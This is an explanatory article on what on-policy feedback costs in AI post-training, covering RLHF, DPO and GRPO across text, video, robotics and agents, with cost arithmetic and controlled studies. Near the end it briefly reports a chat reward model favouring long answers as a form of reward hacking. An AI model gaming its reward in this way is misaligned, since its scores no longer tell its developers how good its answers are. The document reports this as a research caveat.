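# The cost of on-policy feedback where model outputs are slow or expensive

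## How models learn from feedback on their own outputs

Developers train most modern AI models in two phases. In pretraining, a model learns to predict a very large amount of text, images or recorded actions. In post-training, developers change how the model behaves, and much of this work uses feedback. The model produces outputs, a person or program judges them, and an update makes the better ones more probable. Feedback is on-policy when the outputs come from the current version of the model. "Policy" means the model, seen as a rule that turns an input into a probability distribution over outputs or actions. A rollout is one complete output or episode from a policy, such as an answer, a video or a robot's attempt at a task.

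When a chatbot writes a muddled paragraph, the developer can generate sixteen more for the same request, score them with a program and update the model. When the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero, each phase of sampling produced 8,192 answers, 16 per question, according to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A robot that folds a shirt with the collar face down has to try again on a real table, and between attempts somebody has to flatten the shirt and record whether the fold was right. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) trained a robot model to fold one orange T-shirt, collar up, within 200 seconds. Two rounds of 600 attempts brought the success rate to 97%. Those 1,200 attempts would take about 67 hours of robot time if each ran to the limit, yet they number only about a seventh of the answers R1-Zero wrote in one phase.

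### Sampling, judging, updating

In both cases, developers sample rollouts from the model, judge them, and update the model's parameters. They then sample again, because the updated model makes different mistakes. *TeleBoost* (2026), a report on post-training a video generator, describes the same cycle. The model makes several videos for one text prompt, automatic judges score each video, and the update favours those that score higher than the rest of the group.

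To judge the shirt attempts, people first mark each one as a success or a failure. Amin and colleagues then train a second network, called a value function, to predict how many steps remain until success. Actions that compare well enough with that prediction are labelled "positive", and the rest "negative". The robot model trains on every recorded action together with its label, and at run time the developers supply the "positive" label to get the better behaviour.

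Most language model training uses a more direct update. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes the main methods in a common form, in which each method raises or lowers the probability of an output by an amount the paper calls the gradient coefficient. The methods differ in where the outputs come from, who or what judges them, and how the judgement determines the coefficient.

### Four training methods

**Supervised fine-tuning** trains a model to reproduce example outputs one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Every example has equal weight, and the model gets no feedback on its own outputs. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this stage as teaching format and the basics of following instructions. For a robot, the examples are usually recordings of a person steering the arms.

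**Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF)** starts from a model that can already follow requests. People compare pairs of its outputs, and developers fit a reward model, a learned judge, to those comparisons. The usual assumption is that the chance of people preferring one output to another depends only on the difference between their reward scores, through the logistic function σ. A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning the comparison. The model then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning maximises

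average reward − β × (divergence of the policy from a reference model).

The reference is normally the model after supervised fine-tuning, and β controls how far the policy can drift from it. The penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on outputs similar to those it was trained on, and because without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

**Direct preference optimization (DPO)** removes both the separate reward model and the sampling. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the RLHF objective above and solved it for the reward. The result is β log(π/π₀), where π is the trained model's probability for the output and π₀ the reference model's, plus a term that depends on the input alone. In a comparison of two outputs for the same input that extra term cancels. The developer can therefore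 train the policy on preference pairs directly, with the loss

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log[π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)] ),

where y⁺ is the preferred output and y⁻ the rejected one. Each pair raises the preferred output relative to the other, with more force where the model currently ranks the two wrongly. Nothing in this loss calls for a new rollout. In the original recipe the reference model writes the pairs and people label them once, but Rafailov and colleagues expected practitioners to reuse public data sets, which is a large part of DPO's appeal when rollouts are expensive.

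**Group relative policy optimization (GRPO)**, which *DeepSeekMath* introduced, goes the other way and asks for many rollouts per input. The model produces a group of G outputs, each output i receives a score rᵢ, and its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores).

If four answers to one question score 8, 6, 5 and 5, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the advantages are 1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update makes the first answer more probable and the last two less probable, and does not push the second either way. Code that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gives advantages of 1.41, 0, −0.71 and −0.71. *OR Else* (2026) lists this convention among the things that affect the estimate. A clipping rule with a 20% limit stops the update from pushing up the probability of a token in an above-average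 answer once the token is 20% more probable than when the model sampled it.

If all four answers score 5, every difference from the mean is zero. Implementations avoid dividing by zero by putting a floor under the standard deviation or adding a small constant to it, so all four advantages are zero. The developer has paid for four rollouts and learned nothing about which to prefer. Rare successes, by contrast, get large advantages. One correct answer among sixteen gets an advantage of 3.9, while each correct answer in an evenly split group gets 1.0. Some researchers drop the standard deviation to remove this extra weight. Lambert points out that the model may have the most to learn from questions it almost always gets wrong, so it isn't clear that dropping it is the right choice.

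GRPO uses less memory than proximal policy optimization (PPO), the older algorithm it simplifies. PPO needs a value model about the same size as the policy, which GRPO replaces with the group average. In exchange, GRPO needs more rollouts, and *DeepSeekMath* uses 64 per question. This tradeoff is a good one for text, and *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) finds that most on-policy methods for language models are now GRPO variants. GRPO is a much less natural fit for robots, as Lambert also notes, because a fair comparison requires returning the world to the same starting state for every member of the group.

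### Three distinctions that discussions run together

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, call learning on-policy when the current model generated the outputs it learns from, and off-policy when those outputs came from any other source, such as a person, a stronger model or an older version of the same model.

In practice, how on-policy training is varies by degree. The *DeepSeekMath* team made a single update after each sampling phase, so every rollout came from the model it was used to update. For R1-Zero, DeepSeek split the 8,192 answers into 16 batches and updated on them in turn. By the last batch, the model was 15 updates past the one that generated the answers, so that data had a staleness of 15. Lambert describes these algorithms as on-policy in their derivation and slightly off-policy in most real use. This is mostly because hardware sits idle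 if training waits for the longest answer in a batch. Many developers therefore sample and train at the same time on separate machines and accept some staleness. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, kept training stable with rollouts up to 128 updates old, though they needed a special correction to do it. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) cautions that a mismatch between the data and the current model can degrade learning.

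Training is **offline** if it uses a data set that developers fixed in advance, and **online** if new data are added as it runs. Huang and colleagues' stale rollouts are both online and off-policy, because new data keep arriving but always come from an older model. *Soft Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a system that can mix newly generated rollouts with stored ones from disk. Offline training is almost never on-policy. Even preference pairs that a model wrote just before DPO began are on-policy only for the first update, and become more off-policy as the model changes.

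Papers use "online" and "offline" inconsistently enough to mislead readers. *DeepSeekMath* uses "online" for data from the current model and "offline" for data from the initial fine-tuned one, which is nearly the distinction between on-policy and off-policy data. Amin and colleagues call their robot updates "offline" because they collect a batch, retrain and repeat, even though each batch includes new attempts by the latest policy.

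Data are called **human or synthetic** according to who wrote or judged them, and both people and models can be involved, as when people rate answers that a model wrote. If the current model answers a question and a second model grades the answer against a written set of rules, the data are synthetic because no person takes part, and on-policy because the feedback concerns what the model does now. A recording of a person steering a robot's arms through a fold is human and off-policy, because the robot's own policy chose none of those movements. Synthetic data can also be off-policy. Lambert reports that developers built preference pairs for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM3 by taking the preferred answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and the rejected one from a Qwen model about a fiftieth of the size. Knowing that data are synthetic is therefore not enough to tell whether they match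 the model in training, and criticisms of synthetic data and of off-policy data need separate evidence.

### What counts as alignment

Alignment ranges from following the prompt to avoiding harm. Zhao and colleagues point out that "better" depends on the setting, and may mean preferred answers, more reliable reasoning or less harmful behaviour. The table separates quality from safety in four domains where rollouts are slow or expensive.

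| Domain | Quality | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Video generation | The clip matches the prompt and camera directions, looks right, and stays coherent from frame to frame | The clip contains nothing harmful or abusive |
| Robotics | The robot finishes the task in time and to the standard the user wanted | Nobody gets hurt and nothing gets broken on the way |
| Long-horizon agents (models that work through many steps with software tools) | The agent completes the job the user meant | The agent stays within its permissions, destroys nothing, and reports honestly on its work |
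| Scientific simulation and experiment | The prediction or design holds up in the full simulation or the laboratory | The work yields no dangerous substance or procedure |

Measures of success often cover only the middle column. *RoboColosseum* (2026), a benchmark of robot tasks in real homes, includes loading a washing machine. The robot succeeds if a T-shirt and a pair of pants are completely inside the drum, and released, within 150 seconds, even if it dents the machine. Amin and colleagues' espresso task does rule out critical mistakes such as spilling the coffee, so it covers a little of the right-hand column.

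Developers who train for safety often combine it with other goals. The *TeleBoost* pipeline can score safety alongside visual quality, motion and fit to the text, and then combines the scores into one training signal. The combined score can rise while the safety score falls, so a higher total is weak evidence that a model is less harmful. DeepSeek added learned rewards for helpfulness and safety to the rule-based rewards for reasoning in R1's final reinforcement learning stage, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024).

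### Where the expense arises

Some outputs take a lot of computation to produce. A diffusion model turns noise into images step by step, so one video takes dozens to hundreds of passes through the model, and then the system must decode every frame. Long reasoning has a similar problem on a smaller scale, with answers of 10,000 to 100,000 tokens or more. But a robot's commands take almost no computation. The model behind the shirt-folding robot controls its arms 50 times a second.

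For the robot, carrying out the output is the expensive part. It has to wait for the cloth to move, and somebody has to clear up after a failed attempt before it can try again. An agent may write a command in a second and then wait an hour for the software it started. A model can propose a molecule just as fast, but a laboratory may need weeks to make and test it, and faster chips do little to shorten such delays.

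**Judging** can be expensive even when the other two are not. A program can check a maths answer against a known solution with very little compute. In the robot trials, human raters assessed each episode on several measures of quality, which the researchers combined into one verdict of success or failure. Video is hard to judge for a different reason, which is that many different clips can satisfy the same prompt. *TeleBoost* also found that automatic judges were sensitive to details such as frame rate and resolution, so inexpensive scores may be unreliable.

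A substitute for fresh feedback usually saves only some of the time and expense of collecting it. A reward model replaces the human rater, but the developer still has to generate every video that it scores. A world model, which is a learned simulator, replaces the robot's physical attempts, but the simulated attempts still have to be judged. Stored data that is already labeled requires no new ratings, videos or physical attempts, but it provides no feedback on what the current model does.

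## What a fresh sample costs

If every step uses new rollouts and the batch size stays fixed, an on-policy training run costs

N × B × G × (p + c + j) + N × u.

Training takes N steps, with B inputs per step and G samples per input. Each sample costs p to produce, c to carry out and j to judge. The cost of consequences, c, also covers restoring the starting state afterwards. Each update to the model costs u. DPO on stored pairs that already have labels avoids all of these costs except N × u, the total cost of the updates.

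The formula optimistically assumes that every rollout is useful. *Miles v0.1* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source training system that can discard GRPO groups whose members all score the same or that have become too stale. If only a fraction f of the rollouts contributes to an update, each useful rollout costs (p + c + j)/f.

Choosing inputs better raises f. In *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts*, Kim, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on maths questions in two ways. Ordinary GRPO sampled 64 answers to each of 128 questions, or 8,192 answers per step. Their method, Pilot-Commit, sampled 16 answers to each of 384 questions, dropped the questions that the model nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, and sampled 48 more answers to each of up to 128 that remained. Pilot-Commit used 12,288 answers per step, 50% more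 than GRPO, but it matched GRPO's best accuracy after 1.04 million answers in total, against 1.56 million for GRPO, or about 85 steps instead of 190.

Pilot-Commit's gain mostly disappeared when answers were scarce. With 16 answers per question, it saved almost nothing in two of the four settings that Kim and colleagues tried. This matters for expensive rollouts, because a developer who can generate only four videos per prompt has very few to use for a pilot.

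### Waiting time

Waiting time needs a separate calculation, because extra machines can shorten the wait without reducing the work. Four times as many GPUs (the chips that do most AI computation) can often produce the same images in a quarter of the time, using the same number of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour).

In *SPOTLIGHT*, Lai, An and colleagues (2026) post-trained Qwen-Image, a 20-billion-parameter image generator, on four Nvidia H100 GPUs. Generation and the update each took about half of every step. Adding twelve GPUs cut generation time to a quarter, but the update stayed on the original four and took as long as before, so a step would last about 62.5% of its original time. If the developer pays for all 16 GPUs throughout, a 1.6-fold speedup requires 2.5 times as much GPU time per step.

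Lai and colleagues made this trade much cheaper with spot GPUs, spare machines that a cloud provider can take back at short notice. At the 71.5% discount they cite, the faster run costs only about 16% more than the slow one. They also used the spot GPUs during the update, and report total costs 1.4 to 6.4 times lower than with earlier systems.

If the developer accepts some staleness and runs generation and updates at the same time, a step takes about as long as the slower of the two, rather than the sum of both.

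Adding robots also increases the number of trials per hour, but each trial takes just as long. Each robot also needs its own table, its own repairs and an attendant.

### A worked example: 72,000 videos

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BlockAlign*, give enough detail to fill in most of the formula for video. The team, at Alibaba, post-trained MiniMax-H3, a 33-billion-parameter video generator, with a version of DPO fitted to a faster copy of the model that needs 10 denoising steps instead of 50. (Human raters preferred the result to the original fast copy on 51% of prompts, and the original on 35%.)

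The run used 96 Nvidia H200 GPUs in 12 groups of eight. In each step, every group took one prompt and made four videos, one after another. A commercial vision-language model, which accepts video frames and text, then judged the four, and the best and worst became a preference pair. The run therefore produced 48 videos per step, or 72,000 over 1,500 steps. If every video were 15 seconds long, the maximum length in the run, the footage would total 300 hours.

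| | 50 denoising steps | 10 denoising steps |
|---|---|---|
| One 15-second video on eight GPUs | about 5 minutes | about 1 minute |
| Four videos | 20 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Judging and update | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| One training step | 24 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Generation over the whole run | 48,000 GPU-hours | 9,600 GPU-hours |
| Whole run | 57,600 GPU-hours (extrapolated) | 19,200 GPU-hours (measured) |
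| Generation's share | 83% | 50% |

Zhu and colleagues timed single steps at both speeds but ran only the 10-step version to the end, which took 200 hours. The generation totals, the shares and the four minutes for judging and updating are calculated here from their rounded timings.

Generation now takes a fifth of the GPU-hours it did before, but the whole run still takes a third, because the other four minutes of each step did not change. Even if generation took no time, the run would need 9,600 GPU-hours, so faster sampling can at most halve the current total. A slow judge also adds GPU-hours, because 96 GPUs sit waiting for it, and each extra minute per step adds 2,400 over the run.

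The 19,200 GPU-hours don't include the compute needed to make the 10-step copy, though a company that wants to serve videos quickly would probably make one anyway. They also don't include any fees for the commercial judge.

Zhu and colleagues say in two places that cost drove their choice of method, which readers often have to guess. They write that the amount of compute ruled out testing every combination of their training data and settings. When they tried a method that generates eight videos per prompt, they stopped after 400 steps, citing the higher cost of generating and scoring the videos.

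### From GPU-hours to dollars

Lai and colleagues illustrate the expense of post-training with a video model that took 4,160 H200 GPU-days and $200,000. These figures come from *Open-Sora 2.0* (2025), where they cover one full training run for a video generator, starting from an existing image model. That run included no reinforcement learning, so the figures are poor evidence of what on-policy feedback costs.

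Open-Sora's training took 4,160 GPU-days, or 99,840 GPU-hours, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. At that rate, the MiniMax-H3 run, with 10 denoising steps per video, cost about $38,400, or 53 cents per video including judging and the update. With 50 denoising steps, it would have cost $115,200, or $1.60 per video. The 10-step run used about a fifth as many GPU-hours as all of Open-Sora's training. That is a lot for 1,500 training steps that updated only small add-on sets of weights, although MiniMax-H3 is also about three times the size of the image model that Open-Sora started from.

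Two dollars per GPU-hour is too low for late 2026. Downing (2026), in *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim*, reported a rent of $13,200 a month for four H200s, or about $4.50 per GPU-hour if they run all month. Even the older H100 rented for $2.74 an hour in actual transactions in mid-October, and the median advertised rate was $3.53 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). At $4.50, the MiniMax-H3 run would cost about $86,000, or $1.20 per video, and the 50-step version about $259,000. A laboratory that rents thousands of GPUs on a long contract presumably pays less per GPU-hour than a firm that rents four.

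### Costs across domains

**Text.** *DeepSeek-R1* reports that the R1-Zero run took about 101,000 GPU-hours on H800 chips, over 10,400 steps of 512 answers each. That is 68 GPU-seconds per answer, including the training update, or about 4 cents at $2 per GPU-hour. Generating the answer is the main use of compute, and Kim and colleagues likewise describe generation as the dominant use of compute in on-policy training for language models.

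Low prices let text developers use many rollouts. In the experiments of Kim and colleagues, the runs that reached their target accuracy used between 0.47 million and 42 million rollouts. If each rollout took as much compute as a MiniMax-H3 video, even 0.47 million would take about 125,000 GPU-hours, more than all of Open-Sora's training. A recipe that works well for text can therefore be too expensive for video, even if the method itself is no worse.

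**Agents.** *Miles v0.1* describes a run that trained GLM-5.2, a 744-billion-parameter language model, on command-line tasks. The run used 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs, half for generation and half for training, and each update used 64 trajectories. The median time for the first 30 measured steps was 263 seconds, so each trajectory took about 4.4 GPU-minutes, including its share of the update. Each trajectory also needed its own sandbox, an isolated environment that the system deletes when the episode ends.

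Such an episode lasts much longer than the GPU time it uses. The system kept up to 128 trajectories open at once, but only 90 to 100 were generating text because the others were waiting for a command to finish. If the run stayed near that limit and discarded little, the average episode lasted about nine minutes and used a little over two GPU-minutes for generation. The system stopped any episode after 30 turns or one hour. An episode that used the full hour would span about 14 model updates, so its first actions would come from a much older version than its last.

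**Robots.** Suppose, for illustration, that a shirt-folding trial like those of Amin and colleagues runs to its 200-second limit, that resetting and scoring take another minute, and that one person paid $30 an hour attends throughout. The labour for one trial then costs a little over $2, less than twice the price of a MiniMax-H3 video at current rental prices. This estimate excludes buying and repairing the robot.

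The main difficulty is time. One robot would need 5,200 hours, or about seven months without a break, to perform 72,000 trials of this length. Finishing in 200 hours, as the MiniMax-H3 run did, would take 26 robots working day and night, each with an attendant.

**Laboratory tests and simulations.** Prices vary too much for a single figure to be representative. Many computer simulations can run in parallel if the budget allows, as with video. A laboratory test is more like a robot trial, but with a much longer wait. If making and testing a batch of molecules takes two weeks, 1,500 training steps take more than 57 years, regardless of batch size.

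| Rollout | Cost of one | Not counted | Largest expense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text answer (R1-Zero) | 68 GPU-seconds on H800s, update included | Preliminary and failed runs | Production |
| 15-second video (Zhu and colleagues) | 16 GPU-minutes on H200s, judging and update included | Judge's fees; making the 10-step copy | Production |
| Robot trial (Amin and colleagues) | Up to 200 seconds of robot time, plus an assumed minute for reset and scoring | Robot purchase and repairs; computing | Consequences |
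| Agent trajectory (*Miles v0.1*) | 4.4 GPU-minutes on GB300s, update included, plus a sandbox for up to an hour | Sandbox rent | Production; consequences if commands run for long |
| Laboratory test | Two weeks per batch (assumed for illustration) | Materials and staff | Consequences |

The GPU figures give only a rough comparison because a GB300 does much more computation per minute than an H800.

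### Which costs are falling

Production costs are falling fastest. Besides cutting the number of denoising steps, developers can compress the video that the model works on. *Open-Sora 2.0* describes a compressor that represents a five-second clip with 19,000 tokens instead of 76,000, and reports generation more than ten times as fast. The speedup is so large because attention relates every token to every other, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of tokens.

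Some of the time it takes to get a fresh sample has nothing to do with the model. *Miles v0.1* describes a video training run in which the record of a small batch of rollouts could amount to gigabytes. Receiving and unpacking the data more efficiently cut the rollout stage from 157 seconds to 88, and the whole step from 322 seconds to 252. Nearly half the time that seemed to go to generating videos had gone to moving files. Published timings therefore reflect a particular system, and a developer with better software may be able to get fresh feedback faster.

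The cost of judging is falling too, at least where a model can replace people. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) trains a video generator with an off-the-shelf vision-language model as the judge, which removes the need to collect human preferences or train a reward model. The judge still takes computing power and memory, because the method has to backpropagate through both models, and in the main set-up the judge has 7 billion parameters to the generator's 1.3 billion. Such judges may also not be accurate enough. Zhu and colleagues found it difficult to obtain a ready-made reward model that could improve their strongest generators with fine-grained scores.

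The wait for an action's consequences is the hardest part of sampling to shorten, because faster chips do little to help. The one-hour cap in the GLM-5.2 run limits the expense, but it also prevents the model from finishing any longer job during training. Robot developers can shorten the reset or have one person watch several machines, but the cloth still falls at the same speed. The same limits apply to anyone who wants to run thousands of trials in search of a rare unsafe action.

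A developer who cannot shorten each round can run fewer of them. Amin and colleagues used two rounds of 600 shirt-folding attempts, while the MiniMax-H3 run used 1,500 rounds of 48 videos. Larger rounds spread the fixed waiting time over more data, but the model changes a great deal between collections, so most of its training uses rollouts from an outdated version of the policy.

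## What is lost by learning from another policy's outputs

Training on rollouts from an outdated model, or from any other source, can leave a new mistake uncorrected. Suppose a model summarises contracts, and each summary is either short and accurate, accurate but padded, or short but missing the termination date. The summaries in the stored preference pairs came from an older model that never left out the date, so every pair compares a short, accurate summary with a padded one. The table shows the model before training and two models that DPO could produce from those pairs.

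| Summary | Before training | Possible result 1 | Possible result 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 50% | 90% | 50% |
| Accurate but padded | 49% | 9% | 5% |
| Missing the date | 1% | 1% | 45% |

Under both models, a short, accurate summary is ten times as probable as a padded one. The DPO loss on these pairs depends only on that ratio, so it is the same for both models, even though one of them leaves out the date 45% of the time. How the network generalises determines which model the developer gets, and the developer can't tell which it is from the loss on the stored pairs. If the developer sampled four summaries from the worse model, at least one would lack the date with 91% probability, and a judge who checks dates could mark it down.

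### How coverage affects the number of samples

Researchers analyse this problem in terms of coverage, which is how well the training data represent the outputs that the desired policy would produce. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, worked out how many extra samples poor coverage requires. (This is a different team from the one behind Pilot-Commit.)

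In the simplified setting, a policy multiplies the starting model's probability for each output by a factor that depends on the output's features, such as its length or whether it gives the date. Each feature has a weight, and training has to find the weights of the desired policy. The judge's preferences follow the same logistic rule as in RLHF.

The error ε is the distance between the trained weights and the desired policy's weights, so ε = 0.1 does not mean that one output in ten is bad.

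The coverage number C compares how much the features vary in the desired policy's outputs with how much they vary in the training outputs. If the desired policy mentions a warranty in half of its summaries and the stored summaries used for training mention one in 1%, the variances are 0.25 and about 0.01, so C is at least 25. If the stored summaries never mention a warranty, C is infinite. Training on samples from the desired policy would give C = 1. Formally, C is the largest value for any policy within a distance R of the desired one, where R limits how far away the starting model can be. In the worst case, C grows exponentially with R.

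Kim, Yun and colleagues proved that a learner confined to the starting policy's samples needs, in the worst case, on the order of

C / ε²

preference pairs. The labels are noisy, so the error falls only with the square root of the number of pairs, and halving it takes four times as many. Poor coverage multiplies the whole requirement by C.

On-policy DPO works in rounds. The current model writes a batch of pairs, the judge labels them, and DPO fits new weights. If the first batch has at least about C pairs, the new weights are closer to the desired ones. The updated model's outputs then cover the desired policy better, so each pair in the next batch is more informative. The error shrinks by a constant factor per round, and the total is on the order of

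C × ln(1/ε).

Poor coverage at the start means that both approaches need more data. The on-policy learner needs extra data in each of a few rounds, while the offline learner needs it for every pair required for precision.

### A break-even price

Suppose that a fresh pair costs F and a stored pair costs S, each including its share of the update. On-policy training then costs about F × C × ln(1/ε), and training on stored pairs costs about S × C/ε². C cancels, so the stored pairs are cheaper overall only if

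F/S > (1/ε²) / ln(1/ε).

The threshold is about 9 at ε = 0.3 and about 43 at ε = 0.1. A developer who needs only a rough match to the desired policy can therefore justify using stored data at a much smaller discount than one who needs a close match.

Each step of the MiniMax-H3 run took about eight minutes. If the update took one of those minutes, which is a guess, a step on stored videos with labels would take an eighth as long as a step on fresh ones, so F/S would be 8. Fresh videos would then be the better choice even at ε = 0.3. With the original 50-step generator, F/S would be 24, and stored videos would be better at ε = 0.3 but not at ε = 0.1.

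These thresholds are only orders of magnitude, because the formula ignores constants. The offline figure is a worst case, and training on stored data may work much better on an ordinary task. The guarantee for on-policy DPO grows faster with the number of features than the offline bound does, and it is unclear how much of that gap is real. A real network also doesn't have a short, fixed list of features, so its ε and C can't just be looked up.

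Another limit on the comparison matters more in practice, because even perfectly chosen pairs have noisy labels. The full on-policy requirement is therefore the larger of C × ln(R/ε) and R²/ε². When R²/ε² is larger, fresh data have an advantage of only about C/R². With C = 100 and R = 5, for example, that is a factor of 4, so good stored pairs only need to cost less than a quarter as much as fresh ones, not 1/43 as much, however small ε is.

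If a developer generates and labels stored samples for a single run, each costs about as much as a fresh one, and the saving disappears. In the video example, sharing one stored set among 20 runs would bring F/S to about 6. Found data, such as recorded footage or public preference sets, can be cheaper still because other people have already paid to produce it. Even when stored data don't save money, they save time, because a developer can produce all of them in parallel, whereas each on-policy round has to wait for the previous update.

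### Mistakes that compound

In a task with many steps, a policy's actions affect which situations it encounters next. A driver who drifts towards the edge of the road sees views that a careful driver's recordings don't contain. A model trained only on those recordings may respond badly to such views and drift further.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell quantified in 2010 how a learner's mistakes can compound. Suppose a learner imitates an expert and makes a mistake with probability q per step in situations the expert would meet. Over T steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as T²q, compared with Tq if mistakes didn't affect each other. In the simplest bad case, every step after the first mistake also goes wrong. With q = 0.1%, a 100-step task then has about 5 wrong steps on average, and a 200-step task has about 19.

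Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and the learner trains on the recordings.
2. The learner performs the task itself, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the action the expert would have taken.
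3. The developer adds these labels to all the earlier data, retrains the learner and returns to step 2.

The expert's actions are off-policy data, but they respond to situations the learner reached. If the expert can recover from any single mistake with a small, fixed loss in performance, the total loss from mistakes grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps, T, instead of T². In the worst case, the expert cannot recover from a mistake, and the guarantee is no better than for ordinary imitation.

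Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart could fall off the track. More laps from the human expert didn't help ordinary imitation, because the laps were very similar and rarely showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off after 5 rounds of one lap each, and never did after 15. In Super Mario Bros., the learner often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so its play never showed the learner how to get free.

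Purely on-policy data can be repetitive. In the early rounds, Mario stayed stuck in the same place for long periods, which produced many nearly identical examples. When the expert took some of the actions in those rounds, Mario eventually travelled slightly further, averaging 3,030 units per stage instead of 2,980.

The gain also depends on how much a policy's outputs affect its later inputs. Ross and colleagues tried DAgger on handwriting recognition, where the previous predicted letter was only a small part of the input for the next one. Accuracy rose from 83.6% to 85.5%, a much smaller change than in the games.

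Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the penalty for long tasks isn't inevitable. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which language models normally use. They assumed that the learner uses the same parameters at every step, that the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, and that the learner's network is capable of representing the expert exactly. With n demonstrations, the chance of departing from the expert at any point in an episode is then at most about

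(complexity of the set of possible policies) / n,

however long the episode is. A departure can lose at most the whole episode's reward. If that reward is fixed, as with a single mark for success, length adds no penalty. If every step earns a reward, the loss grows in proportion to T. Foster and colleagues also proved that no online method can improve on this in general under the same assumptions.

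Foster and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell, who took the mistake rate q as given. Foster and colleagues asked how low q becomes with a suitable loss function and enough data. Their experiments mostly agreed with the theory. A simulated walker and an Atari player did about as well relative to their experts on long episodes as on short ones. When the task was to close brackets in the right order, performance fell as sequences grew longer, because the expert's behaviour became harder to represent.

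The assumption that the learner can represent the expert is probably the weakest in practice. The kart's controller was a linear function of a 25-by-19-pixel image, and Mario's expert was a planner with access to internal game state that the learner couldn't see. Probably neither learner could copy its expert exactly. When even the best available policy makes some mistakes per step, the quadratic penalty can return. A robot imitating a person with better eyesight and touch has a similar problem, which is one reason to collect human corrections during the robot's own attempts.

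### What controlled comparisons found

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind made an early controlled comparison, using the same loss and changing only the source of the answers. The offline runs used stored answers, while the online runs used answers from the current model, labelled by a preference model. The preference model was trained on the same stored comparisons, so the online runs had no additional human feedback.

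Online training reached higher peak performance on all four data sets (summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat) and generally performed better at the same divergence from the starting model. The difference at the peak was smaller for harmlessness and chat. Tang and colleagues searched over settings for the offline runs but used one fixed setting for the online runs, so unequal tuning doesn't explain online training's advantage. However, they did not equalise the compute used by the two methods.

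In tests, neither wider coverage nor better answers in the stored data convincingly explained the gap. Offline models were better at identifying the preferred answer in a stored pair but worse at writing answers. Stored data helped more when they came from a model close to the starting policy, which is some evidence that coverage is not just variety. In Kim, Yun and colleagues' explanation, coverage improves as the model changes, and one large, varied data set doesn't reproduce that.

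Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, measured how often the data need refreshing. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how many updates they made before switching to the latest model to generate answers. A program checked the maths answers, while a reward model scored the chat answers, and the best and worst of these formed a preference pair. The table gives accuracy on Math500, a set of maths problems, and the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares answers with those of a reference model.

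| Model writing the answers | Math500 | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Starting model throughout (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9% | Too unstable |
| Refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Refreshed every 5 updates | Not tested | 78.7% |
| Refreshed every update (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Offline training achieved a little over half of the online gain in maths and a little under half in chat. Refreshing every 10 updates recovered nearly all of the rest. The maths differences between the refreshed runs are about as large as their standard errors, so they don't show that refreshing every 100 updates is better than refreshing every update. These results come from a single starting model. The chat reward model also favoured long answers, a form of reward hacking that the length correction may not fully remove.

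Frequent sampling also caused problems. In the maths runs, the refreshed models varied their word choice much less, and their answers sometimes became very short when the reference model stayed fixed. According to *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), relying too heavily on on-policy data is very likely to make training unstable and can sharply reduce performance.

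Fresh data can also be worse from the start. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained three models with DPO for two rounds. Each round used either stored answers from the public data set UltraFeedback or fresh answers from the model itself. The same automatic judge labelled both kinds, so that labelling differences wouldn't affect the comparison. They scored the models by AlpacaEval win rate, corrected for length.

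| Training data | Llama-3 (8B) | Zephyr (7B) | Phi-2 (2.7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Stored | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Stored, then fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, then stored | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, then fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Fresh data were best for Llama-3 in both rounds. Zephyr did best with stored data in the first round and fresh data in the second, and it did worse after two fresh rounds than after a single stored round. Phi-2 barely improved with any of the data. Sun and colleagues suggest that a weak model first needs varied examples to learn what the judge prefers, and that a stronger model benefits more from good answers close to its own.

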